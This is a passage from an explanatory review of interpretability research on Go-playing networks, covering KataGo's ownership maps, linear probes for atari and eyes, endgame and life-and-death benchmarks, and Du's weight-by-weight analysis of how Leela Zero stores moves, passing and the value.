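KataGo can also report the standard deviation of ownership across the search, which helps with the ambiguity in the five-by-five map. Suppose the ten points on the left average 0.2. If they are +1 in 60% of the positions in the search tree and −1 in the rest, the standard deviation is 0.98, and the group lives in some lines and dies in others. If they are 0.2 in every position, the standard deviation is zero, and none of the lines settles whether the group lives. KataGo can also report a separate ownership map for each candidate move, so a user can see which move saves a group.

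Other added outputs are more useful for the search than for the reader. KataGo's *New Nets, Stronger Search, Distributed Client, Many Bugfixes* says that the networks that came with version 1.8.0 had new outputs that might improve the search. Version 1.13.0 added another policy output, called the optimistic policy in KataGo's *Better models and search and training, many improvements*.

### Territory before KataGo

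Predicting who will own each point predates KataGo. In GoCNN, an open-source project, Justin Gilmer trained a network on eight input planes to predict only ownership. He hoped that a good enough evaluator would let Go programs drop random playouts and search the way chess programs did, though according to the project's description, this network would probably not be good enough.

Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues (no connection to KataGo's author, David Wu) combined the idea with a value network in 2018. Their network estimated the winning chance for 41 score handicaps, from −20 to 20, instead of one. David Wu credits them with exploring ownership and score targets before he did. He says the extra targets made their predictions of game results more accurate and their program, CGI, slightly stronger. As far as he knew, KataGo was the first to publicly use such targets in self-play.

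All these networks predicted territory because their designers trained them to. The lightvector network with the 16 pooled channels had learned only to predict human moves, but one of its channels roughly detected territory. Another was active along unfinished borders and negative inside settled territory.

In one of his pictures, the territory channel treats a white group in the upper right as dead and assigns the area around it to Black. A channel that only spread outwards from each stone would assign that area to White, so the network must combine the positions of the stones with some estimate of whether they will survive.

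It makes sense for a move predictor to develop such a channel, because strong players take risks when they are behind and play safe when they are ahead. Wu presumed that the network used the channel to predict these choices, but his only evidence, as with the ko channel, is pictures. They show that a network can learn something like territory without being trained to predict it, but not how accurate the channel is or what it does.

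A value head even more clearly needs an estimate of territory, since territory decides the winner. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, Wu wrote that a network almost certainly computes something close to territory, perhaps adjusted for how certain each area is.

### A verdict without the reasons

KataGo's ownership head closely resembles a probe, except that training it also changes the trunk. Ownership information in the trunk is therefore expected and isn't evidence that Go networks develop the concept by themselves. The channel in the lightvector network is better evidence on that question, although that evidence comes from a few pictures.

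The ownership head's output also doesn't show how the network reached its prediction. A value of −0.9 for a black group could come from calculating that the group can't make two eyes, or from matching a shape that usually dies. The two methods would give different predictions only for unusual groups, where the shape is misleading but calculating the eyes would still give the right answer.

The ownership map also doesn't show why KataGo chose a move. In the design that Wu describes, the ownership values don't feed into the policy head or the estimate of who will win. The network computes the win estimate from the same 48 channels as ownership, but it first averages each channel over the board. From those averages it could calculate the average of the raw ownership values, before the head squeezes them into their final range. That average isn't quite the score, because two points with raw values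 of 1.5 and 3 have ownership of 0.91 and 0.995. They are almost equally certain territory, but the second counts twice as much in the raw average. The network may correct for this, or it may estimate the winner in some other way.

When the ownership map wrongly shows a group as alive and the value head wrongly predicts a win, both errors probably come from the same place in the trunk. Confirming this would require an intervention, such as patching the activations around the group and checking whether both outputs change together.

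### Ownership maps as a measuring tool

Researchers have begun to use the maps to study games rather than networks. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used them to measure tension, their term for how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another.

The method starts with a KataGo ownership map from a 100-visit search. It treats each group as one unit and each contested area as another, where a contested area is a patch of empty points with ownership between 0.05 and 0.75 in either direction. The program then adds a stone for the player to move on a random empty point, gets a new map and records how far the ownership of each unit has shifted. It does this for five different stones. The link between two units is

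w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19

where d is the distance between the units, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are their shifts in ownership, and E₁ and E₂ depend on their liberties and size. L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. If one added stone shifts two groups by 0.4 and −0.3, the product is −0.12. When the products for different stones have the same sign they reinforce each other in the average, and otherwise they partly cancel. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all links, a number that grows when many units are strongly linked at once.

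By this measure, professionals have played tenser games since 2016 than before. Cerioli and colleagues analysed games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period, and found a significant upward trend (p = 0.002), which they attribute to professionals learning from AI. The timing only partly supports this, because the rise began around 2008, when programs were too weak to teach professionals anything about the whole board. Higher tension also doesn't indicate greater skill, since tension is highest in beginners' games, above even random play, and falls steadily as players improve.

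All of this depends on the ownership maps, so the team compared them with a second engine, Leela Zero. Leela Zero has no ownership head, so the team had it play each position out to the end 200 times, with 20 visits per move, and averaged who owned each point. They did this for 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals. They compared only the empty points, because most stones stay where they are and including them would inflate the agreement.

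The correlation between the two engines was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and it rose as the games went on. The average difference was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 8 to 18 percentage points of probability. If the 200 playouts were independent, chance would account for a difference of at most about 0.06, so most of the gap is real disagreement. Even in the positions with the largest differences, the team judged that the engines broadly agreed about which groups were alive and where the main borders ran.

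The differences grew slightly towards the end of the game, even though the correlation improved. Late in a game, most points have values close to 1 or −1, so if the engines predict different owners for a point, their values can differ by almost 2.

This is reasonable support for using the maps on ordinary professional games. However, the statistical test was weak, because the team compared the agreement with what random numbers would give. A crude rule that assigns each empty point to the nearest stone would also beat that. The agreement also can't show that either engine is right, because both learned from self-play with similar networks and may share mistakes. They may well both misjudge cyclic groups, and fifty positions from normal games would be unlikely to include such a group.

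## Evidence that networks represent atari, eyes and life and death

Wu trained KataGo's ownership head to predict the fate of every group, so it can't show whether networks develop concepts such as atari or eyes by themselves. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for such concepts in two Go networks by testing whether the activations predict the words that human commentators use. They found traces of atari and eyes, but a commentator's words don't reliably indicate what is on the board.

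### Predicting commentary from activations

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. Tomlin and colleagues focused on 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments and a median of 14 words per comment. They recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms each comment contained. They did the same with 60 control words, half of them the most frequent words in the comments and half about as frequent as the Go terms.

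One of the two networks used an architecture by Clark and Storkey, learned by imitation from 228,000 games, and played at the level of a decent amateur. Its input separates each colour's stones by their number of liberties. The other network, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play, and its input includes past positions but no liberty counts.

For each word and each layer, Tomlin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the layer's activations whether the comment on a position contains the word. They also trained probes on the raw input. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random one whose comment doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged the scores over ten splits of the data and kept the best layer for each word.

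| Word | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| life | safety from capture | 0.62 | 0.63 |
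| me | Japanese for eye | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| opponents | (control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Go terms were easier to predict than control words overall (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). They were also easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network with the same architecture (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), so training had added something relevant. The probes for most terms did best in the middle or late layers, which means the networks had computed something a linear probe can't read from the input. The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97 across words.

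Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board itself. Probes for these patterns had an average AUC of 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the Go terms. The pattern probes did best in the early layers.

### Why a mention of atari is a poor label

Tomlin and colleagues point out that commentators often leave out ataris and eyes because everyone can see them, and often discuss things that never happened in the game.

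This limits the score that even a perfect detector could reach. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of positions contain a group in atari, and that commentators use the word in 10% of those positions and in 2% of the rest. Then 68% of the comments that use the word, and 28% of those that don't, are about positions with an atari. A probe that detected atari perfectly would predict the word with an AUC of only 0.70. ELF OpenGo's real score of 0.73 could therefore come from a network that represents atari without errors.

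A high probe score for "atari" could also come from a network that doesn't represent atari. People write about atari during close fights, so a probe might predict the word from how many stones of opposite colours are touching. The control word "opponents" scores 0.89 in ELF OpenGo, higher than every Go term except "pincer", probably because people use it when they discuss particular kinds of position. The way people use a word can also lower its score. "Eye" and "me" name the same thing on the board, but "me" is also an English pronoun, and it scores 0.11 lower.

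The gap between the two networks is also hard to interpret. Atari and eye were easier to predict from ELF OpenGo, although only the imitation network receives liberty counts. This may be because the comments discuss the game move by move, and only ELF OpenGo's input shows which move came last. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that playing strength may also matter.

The probes for patterns are better evidence, because a program computes their labels from the board. But the labels don't show whether a group is alive or dead. The rule counts any connected area of empty points as an eye if stones of one colour surround it and there are no enemy stones inside. On the five-by-five board from earlier, Black's three points in the corner count as an eye whoever moves next, although the next move decides whether Black's group lives. Each label also describes the whole position, so a probe could do well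 by detecting that there is an eye somewhere on the board. Since nearly every late position has an eye, a probe could also do well by detecting that the game is nearly over.

The ladder label is the closest of the four pattern labels to atari. It marks a point if a friendly group has its last liberty there and would have exactly two liberties after playing there. This means the group is in atari, but the label does not depend on whether the chase would succeed. Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns. They were easier to predict from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, so ELF OpenGo holds information related to atari even though it has no liberty inputs.

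However, little of that information may come from training. All four patterns follow from simple rules about nearby stones, and an untrained network also mixes information from neighbouring points. Tomlin and colleagues compared the probe results for Go terms with those from an untrained network, but don't report this comparison for the patterns. They also make no causal claims, so it's unknown whether either network uses the information the probes found.

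### What a direct probe would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe of a Go engine for the number of liberties of each group, its number of eyes or whether it will survive. (Researchers have probed frozen networks for ladders, which comes up later with the tests of transformers.)

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TReC*, recorded KataGo's activations before and after a move to measure how similarly two moves change a position. In 680 positions from five professional games, the similarity between a candidate move and the professional's move correlated only weakly with the distance between them on the board (the median rank correlation was −0.19). The activations therefore seem to reflect more than where a stone lands, but the method doesn't identify what else.

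Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, did test for atari by name, but in LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that the same move gives atari in one position and not in the other. After fine-tuning on Go terms, the model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs, while random guessing would get 25%. Its most common mistake was to call the move an atari in both. When the move was an atari, the model recognised it 70% of the time for groups of two stones and 58% for groups of five or more. The test covers a language model's answers, so it isn't evidence about a Go engine's activations.

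A direct probe needs labels that a program computes for each group. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) took this approach in chess, using positions from 100,000 games to probe AlphaZero for concepts that a program can calculate from the position, such as threats and forks. In Go, liberties are trivial to count. Eyes are harder because the program has to decide how to treat dead stones inside them. Determining whether a group survives is hardest and requires a solver. KataGo's ownership map can't supply that label because it would contain the mistakes that the probe is meant to find.

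The exact liberty count may be the wrong thing to probe for. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu argued that expert play depends on "fighting liberties", roughly the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to connect some stones before safely filling one of the liberties. A probe for the literal count could therefore fail on a network that evaluates such positions well. Wu recommended starting with eyes, since a network only has to count to two.

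The probe's score needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives an example from Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour during play. A linear model that uses where players placed discs, but ignores later colour changes, gets 76% of the squares right. This is enough to explain what a linear probe for black and white discs can read from the network. A probe that instead predicts whether a disc belongs to the player to move recovers information that the simple model lacks.

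KataGo's input planes already encode atari, low liberty counts and permanently safe groups, so probing should focus on groups that have four or more liberties, or that have room for two eyes but haven't made them yet.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a stricter control for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They generated 2,500 boards for each of nine concepts and probed an AlphaZero-style network. They then rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. Scrambling keeps all the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. Only accuracy above that of the control probes counts as evidence that the network encodes the concept.

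Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program used the concepts, on 100 boards for each. By the end of training, it could win with every concept that helps a player connect. But in a quarter of the tests for cells that can no longer affect the result, it wasted moves on those cells. They note that they didn't check whether failing to recognise a concept causes the program to fail to use it.

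Nanda did run a causal test in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He used a linear probe to find the direction in the activations that encodes whose disc is on a square, and changed the activations along that direction. The network then made moves that were legal on the board that the changed activations represented.

A similar test in Go could use pairs like those of Chen and colleagues, where the threatened group has two liberties in one position and three in the other. Across their pairs, KataGo's search gives the key move an average winning chance of 48% when it is an atari and 5% when it isn't. Chen and colleagues selected the pairs partly for this difference, so it doesn't measure KataGo's skill. A researcher would look for pairs where the network's outputs also differ without search, and patch the activations at the group's points. With KataGo, the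 change should be from four liberties to five, say, so that the input planes don't encode it. The test also needs control pairs in which a stone moves but the liberty count stays the same, because moving a stone can change much else about a fight.

### Endgames with exact answers

Without such probes, the remaining evidence is how well engines play in positions where the right answer is known. Husna and Müller compared KataGo with a perfect solver on four sets of endgame positions. The first set contains 22 puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The second contains the same puzzles, redrawn so that provably safe stones separate the contested areas. The third contains 126 positions from perfect games that start from nine of the redrawn puzzles, and the fourth contains 371 positions from reduced versions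 of one large puzzle.

The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo chose a losing move, averaged over five runs. The weak network has 6 blocks and the strong one 18.

| Positions | Number | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 60.0% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Redrawn puzzles | 22 | 64.5% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
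| From perfect games | 126 | 21.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Reduced versions of one puzzle | 371 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have 4 to 10 winning moves, while most of the puzzles have one or two. The extra winning moves also hide some errors. In 345 of the reduced positions, the strong network always chose a winning move, but it chose one of the moves that gain the most locally only 73% of the time.

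More search didn't reliably help. The strong network's results improved at first, then got worse as Husna and Müller raised the limit towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle the only winning move is K1, but KataGo used almost all its later visits on a losing move and gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning. In another, it gave winning and losing moves similarly high ratings.

KataGo also played full games against the solver from winning positions. It won 109 of 120 games from the perfect-game set and all 333 from the reduced puzzle. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, the thesis behind the paper, describes a loss on a nine-by-nine board with several long corridors, which are narrow strips of empty points that the opponent can push into from one end. KataGo seems to misjudge which corridor is worth more, and it often prefers a simple capture of slightly lower value. (The thesis gives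 the search as 100 visits per move and the paper as 500.)

These errors are weak evidence about whether KataGo represents life and death. The puzzles turn on small differences in territory, and White's margin is half a point, so KataGo could represent the fate of every group correctly and still lose by choosing a move worth slightly too little. The redrawn puzzles support this reading, because they make the safe groups easy to recognise but lower the strong network's error rate by only about four percentage points. If misjudged safety were the main cause of the errors, the rate should have dropped much further.

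Husna's breakdown by endgame size supports the same conclusion. The strong network made mistakes only in larger endgames, where it has more moves to compare, while the weak network sometimes failed with only three unsettled points on the board.

### Life-and-death problems with proofs

Proofs of whether a group lives exist for some positions. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025), Shih, Wu and colleagues examined how their solvers handle problems from a classic book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. A relevance zone is the part of the board that matters to a proof. The solver works out this zone during the search, and if a group can live whatever the opponent plays outside it, the solver can ignore all those moves.

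One version of the solver proved 68 of 106 problems within five minutes. A version that stores the patterns inside each zone and reuses them in other positions proved 83. An older method had proved 11. The solver ran out of time on the remaining 23 problems and gave no answer, so these are not errors.

Some evaluations by the neural network that guides the solver's search were badly wrong. In the seven solved problems that Shih and colleagues analysed in detail, the clearest misjudgements involve a rare pattern called ishinoshita, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays in the space they leave to capture some of the opponent's stones. In one problem Black can live this way, but after one of the moves the network rated the position 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. In another, White can live by giving up three stones in the corner, but the network rated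 the position after the first move 0.99 for Black, which the search eventually corrected to −0.95.

Shih and colleagues think the pattern may be too rare in the training data. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding examples and retraining. They chose the seven problems for being interesting, so the results don't give an error rate. KataGo may not make the same mistakes. Its current networks are much larger than this one, which has five blocks of 64 channels and learned from a book of life-and-death problems to save or capture particular stones, with a preference for living quickly.

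A wrong evaluation also doesn't prove that the network lacked the relevant information. In the problem with the three-stone sacrifice, the policy head gave a key move 11%, its second-highest probability, while the value head predicted with near certainty that White would die. The trunk may have contained information about the counter-capture that the policy head used and the value head didn't. Or the policy head may have given the move a high probability because of its shape alone. Distinguishing between these explanations would require both a probe and an intervention.

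The proofs would be good labels for such a probe, better than the book's answers. In two of the seven problems, the solvers found a move that the book doesn't accept. One of these moves saves the group but leaves it with less territory, which the book counts as a failure. KataGo plays for points as well as wins, so it may prefer the book's move there. An experimenter should therefore check whether the engine predicts that the group lives, for instance by using its ownership map, and not just whether it picks the solver's move.

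Shih and colleagues don't report how KataGo does on the 83 solved problems. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection of 1,500 life-and-death problems and uses 600 of them to test language models, with KataGo at 200 visits as a reference. It is less suitable for finding an engine's blind spots because it keeps problems whose solutions experts had checked and a Go engine had confirmed, which may have removed the problems that engines get wrong.

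## How Leela Zero's channels store moves, passing and the value

A probe can only find concepts that a researcher has thought to label. Researchers can also start from a network's outputs and work backwards through its weights. Haoxing Du did this for Leela Zero during an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the results in March 2023 in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. The network Du studied has 40 residual blocks of 256 channels and 47 million weights.

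Each block adds a correction to its input and then replaces any negative result with zero:

x′ = max(0, x + f)

Here x is the number in one channel at one point of the board, and f is the block's correction to it. If f is zero, x passes through unchanged. A channel can therefore carry the same information through all 40 blocks, but the design doesn't force it to. A block could also read information from channel 50 and write it to channel 200, or move it to a neighbouring point.

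### Reading the policy before the last block

To see whether information stays in place, Du used a version of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. The policy head normally receives the activations after the last block. Du instead fed it the activations after each earlier block, without retraining it, and compared the resulting move probabilities with the network's final policy.

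The comparison used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For final probabilities p and earlier ones q, a common form is

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

summed over all the moves. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Suppose the final policy gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10%. An early block that gives them 20%, 20% and 60% has a divergence of 0.70, and a late block that gives them 60%, 25% and 15% has a divergence of 0.02.

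Du numbers the blocks from 0 to 39. On two example boards, the shape of the position is recognisable after block 0. By block 10, the highest-scoring points are nearly the same as the most likely moves in the final policy, though the rest of the output is still noisy. On average over 50 random positions from real games, the output doesn't become very similar to the final policy until after block 30.

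The policy head gives each channel a fixed weight, and its output already looks like a policy when it is applied to the activations after block 10. The channels that matter most to the head must therefore hold similar information after block 10 and after block 39. If the network stored its candidate moves in different channels at those two depths, the head would apply the wrong weights to the earlier activations and produce nonsense. The same argument applies to location, because the head also takes the score for a move from a fixed place on the grid.

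The resemblance in the first few blocks is weaker evidence. The final policy gives almost no probability to occupied points, so an output that only separated empty points from stones would resemble it somewhat. After block 0, each number depends only on stones within three points, which is enough to tell whether a point is empty but not to compare moves across the board. Du doesn't report two controls that would be useful, a comparison with a policy that treats all empty points equally and the same test with the channels shuffled.

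A closer match in later blocks also doesn't mean the choice of move improves steadily. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network is a transformer. Each layer's ranking of the moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers. In a tournament where each player used the top-ranked moves from a different layer, the rating was 1082 Elo after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

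In many puzzles, the chess network also ranked the right move first in its middle layers, then replaced it, often with a safer one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such positions. They got the network to solve 71.7% of these positions by changing the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. They describe Du's test as limited to divergence metrics, and an average divergence would hide cases like these. Such cases matter for blunders in Go because a network that loses a large group may have ranked the saving move first at an earlier block.

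### Channels that change their role

The logit lens mainly tests the channels with large weights in the policy head. For the others, Du relied on pictures of the activations on many boards. Some channels hold the positions of one player's stones throughout the network. Most channels keep the same role for many blocks at a time, but a few change role partway.

A channel can easily change roles between blocks because each block replaces negative numbers with zero. If a channel holds 3 at a point on the board and a block adds −10, the result is 0, and the next block can write a 2 there that stands for something else. A claim about what a channel represents should therefore include which blocks it applies to.

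### The policy head, weight by weight

The policy head is simple enough to interpret directly. Leela Zero begins both heads with a 1×1 convolution, which combines the channels at each point without using neighbouring points. In the policy head, this convolution has two sets of weights and produces two board-sized maps, which can be called f₀ and f₁. A fully connected layer then turns their 722 numbers into 362 scores, one for each point and one for passing, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

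The fully connected layer has about 261,000 weights and could combine distant points in any way. Du found that it does almost nothing of the kind. For a move in column i and row j, counting rows from the top, the score is roughly

score(i, j) ≈ a × f₁(i, j) + b × f₀(i, j + 1)

where a and b are constants. Both maps look like the policy, but f₀ stores every move one row too low. Here is an invented example on a five-by-five board, with dots for zeros.

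```
         f₁                    f₀
    A B C D E             A B C D E
 5  . 2 . . .          5  p p p p p
 4  . . . . .          4  . 2 . . .
 3  . . . 9 .          3  . . . . .
 2  . . . . .          2  . . . 9 .
 1  . . 4 . .          1  . . . . .
```

The network's top move is D3, which has a 9 in f₁. The same 9 is one row lower in f₀, at D2, and the fully connected layer moves it back up. The bottom row of the board doesn't fit into f₀, so the score for C1 comes from f₁ alone. The shift also leaves the top row of f₀ free for something else, marked p.

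Du found that channel 166 makes the largest positive contribution to the map f₁, and channel 24 to the map f₀. After the last block, both channels highlight the moves the network favours, but channel 24 shows them one row lower. The channels with negative contributions mark illegal moves, so the head lowers those moves' scores.

Channel 166 resembles the policy long before the last block. After block 0, it is already active only at empty points. Du treated its activations as scores and measured their KL divergence from the final policy over 50 boards. The divergence depends on the scale of the scores, since scores of 1 and 2 give two moves probabilities of 27% and 73%, while scores of 3 and 6 give 5% and 95%. Du therefore fitted one scaling factor per block. Du did the same for the average of all 256 channels to check that the fitting alone didn't explain channel 166's low divergence.

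These weights are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they are part of the computation that produces the policy. Increasing channel 166 at an empty point after the last block raises the score for a move there, unless the rectifier in the head blocks the change. Du doesn't report increasing it after block 10, which might have no such effect because 29 more blocks can still overwrite the change.

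### Passing on the top edge

Every number in the trunk belongs to a point on the board, but passing isn't tied to any point. KataGo handles this with global pooling. Leela Zero has no pooling, so its trunk has to store information about passing somewhere on the grid. Du found that the score for passing comes mainly from the top row of f₀. This explains the shift, without which the scores for moves on the board's top line would interfere with the information about passing.

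An edge is a reasonable place to store it, since most games use the edges less than the rest of the board. Games use the corners even less, however, and Du couldn't explain why the network doesn't store the information there. A reader of the post suggested giving a similar network extra space outside the board, so that it wouldn't have to shift anything.

The weights show that the score for passing also depends weakly on f₁, and that the third row from the bottom contributes more than the rest of that map. Because the numbers in f₁ are high where the network favours a move, a position whose best moves all lie on that row should have an unusually high probability of passing. Rotating the board should lower that probability.

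Du built an artificial position of this kind and ran the network on it in four orientations. Rotating the board doesn't change the game, so passing is equally good in all four. The probabilities of the other moves looked essentially the same after rotation, but the network gave passing two to three times as much probability in the predicted orientation as in the others.

It's hard to see how anyone would have found this flaw by playing against the engine, so the test is good evidence that Du read the weights correctly. But it covers only one artificial position and the weak contribution from f₁, while the main claim about the top edge rests on the weights themselves. If passing is unlikely in all four orientations, adding just 0.7 to 1.1 to its score doubles or triples its probability.

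The flaw probably makes little difference in real games. AlphaGo Zero's search randomly rotates or reflects each position before the network evaluates it, and an engine that does the same should average out some of the error. AlphaGo Zero also trained on rotated and reflected positions, which pushes the network's outputs to be the same in every orientation, though its weights can remain asymmetric.

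### A checkerboard for the value

Leela Zero's value head has one more layer than its policy head. This design comes from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

1. A 1×1 convolution combines the 256 channels into a single board-sized map, which Du calls the value board. Negative numbers become zero.
2. A fully connected layer computes 256 features from the value board. Again, negative numbers become zero.
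3. The head takes a weighted sum of the features and squeezes it into the range from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win.

No feature can be negative, so the sign of a feature's weight in the last step determines whether it can raise or lower the estimate. Du found that 6 features have positive weights and 49 have negative ones. The other 201 have weights within one ten-millionth of zero, so they have practically no effect.

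Du then plotted which points on the value board contribute to these 55 features. For every feature, the points form a checkerboard-like pattern, and the pattern for the positive features is shifted by one column from the pattern for the negative ones. An idealised version looks like this.

```
    A B C D E
 5  + - + - +
 4  - + - + -
 3  + - + - +
 2  - + - + -
 1  + - + - +
```

Activity at a plus contributes to features that raise the estimate, and activity at a minus contributes to features that lower it. The network may need two sets of points because the value board can't hold negative numbers, so one point can't represent both favorable and unfavorable evidence. That would explain why there are two sets, but not why they alternate instead of each taking half of the board, for example.

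Leela Zero has no single value channel comparable to channel 166. Du found that the value board draws on the 256 channels more evenly than the policy maps do. Du shows the activations of the largest contributors for one position, where the value is −0.938 with White to play, meaning White has about a 3% chance of winning. It's unclear whether activity near a particular group reflects that group's fate, so we can't yet tell from the checkerboard which group the value head has misjudged.

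### Where the checkerboard might come from

Checkerboard patterns are a common problem in convolutional networks that process images. *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) explains that they are usually caused by layers that change the resolution. Layers that enlarge an image can leave the pattern in the output, and layers that shrink it can leave the pattern in the gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the result.

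*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example of the second kind. A 2×2 convolution with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves across an image two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so a quarter of the pixels get a gradient of −1 and the rest get 1, in a regular pattern.

Leela Zero has no layers that change the resolution. In 2023, Du believed that nobody had previously reported checkerboard patterns in a network without such layers, and did not explain them.

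The edges of the board could play a part. A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so on an empty board it can tell two points apart only by their distance from the edge, where the surrounding zeros begin. The value head reads fixed points, so the trunk must somehow line up its pattern with the edges. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) showed that edges can produce patterns by themselves. They gave an image network a blank input and found lines along the borders that thickened from layer to layer and eventually spread inwards.

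For example, an alternating pattern could grow this way from a row of zeros if each number repeatedly changes to 1 minus its left neighbour, with the space beyond the edge counting as zero.

```
 start   0 0 0 0 0 0
 step 1  1 1 1 1 1 1
 step 2  1 0 0 0 0 0
 step 3  1 0 1 1 1 1
 step 4  1 0 1 0 0 0
 step 5  1 0 1 0 1 1
```

An ordinary convolution can apply this rule, and the stripes settle one point further in at each step. A later layer could combine vertical and horizontal stripes into a checkerboard. Such a network can therefore produce the pattern without changing the resolution, but Leela Zero may not do it this way. If it does something similar, the checkerboard should appear near the edges in early blocks and reach the centre in later ones. Anyone could check this with the public weights.

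### One network, few boards

All of Du's findings come from one trained network. Another training run might store passing on a different edge or mark the value with a different pattern. The findings about the weights of the two heads don't depend on which positions were chosen, because the weights are the same on every board. The findings about activations rest on at most 50 boards, and some rest on one or two examples.

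The larger unanswered question is how the trunk's 40 blocks compute which moves are good, since the weights of the heads show only where the network stores its preferred moves. Du also left open how the network computes whether passing is good and how that information reaches the top edge.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller network in more detail. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They inspected all 96 channels and could interpret 75, many of which hold the planned path of a box or the player. As in Leela Zero, the information is often stored a square or two away from its true position, and one channel has a checkered pattern.

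They also tested their labels by changing the activations. Changing the channels for box movements made the network choose a different action in 86% of cases. They then identified the convolution weights that extend a planned path square by square, and found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

Leela Zero has 10,240 block-channel combinations, and Du judged it impractical to map all the important ones even for a single behaviour. For ladders, Du instead looked for a bottleneck and found one in channel 118, which indicates a ladder breaker within the first five blocks.

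## How Leela Zero reads ladders

Beginners learn to read ladders from a few examples, but AlphaZero-style engines learn them late and still make mistakes after millions of games. The board below shows the start of a ladder that would run down and to the left.

```
    A B C D E F G H J
 9  . . . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . X X . .
 7  . . . . a O O X .
 6  . . . . . . X . .
 5  . . . . . . . . .
 4  . . b . . . . . .
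 3  . . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . . .
 1  . . . . c . . . .
```

White's two stones have liberties at E7 and F6. If Black plays a (E7), White can only run to F6, and Black keeps giving atari until White reaches the edge at A2. Black's eleventh move then captures twelve stones. A white stone at b (C4) would be a ladder breaker, so Black shouldn't start the chase if White has a stone there. A white stone at c (E1) would make no difference because it is off the path.

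On a full-size board, a ladder from one corner to the opposite corner takes about 60 moves, and shifting one stone at the far end a few lines sideways can reverse the result. A person doesn't have to imagine all 60 moves, because the pattern repeats and they can follow the diagonal until it meets a stone. A convolutional network has to bring the same information together from across the board, and each block carries it only two board points.

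Search helps less than one might expect. In a post about ELF OpenGo, Facebook AI Research (2019) pointed out that a long sequence of correct moves is unlikely even if each move is likely. At 95% per move, the chance of getting 60 right is about 5%. This exaggerates the problem, because the search returns to the line that looks best and adds a position on each visit, rather than drawing every move afresh. In principle, 60 visits could reach the end. Until then, the search depends on the network's evaluations. If the network wrongly rates the chase as bad for the attacker, the search may stop exploring it long before the capture.

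### Late learning in AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

AlphaGo Zero learned life and death, ko fights and opening play from self-play alone. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, it learned ladders only "much later in training", which surprised the DeepMind team because people learn them early. The paper doesn't give an error rate.

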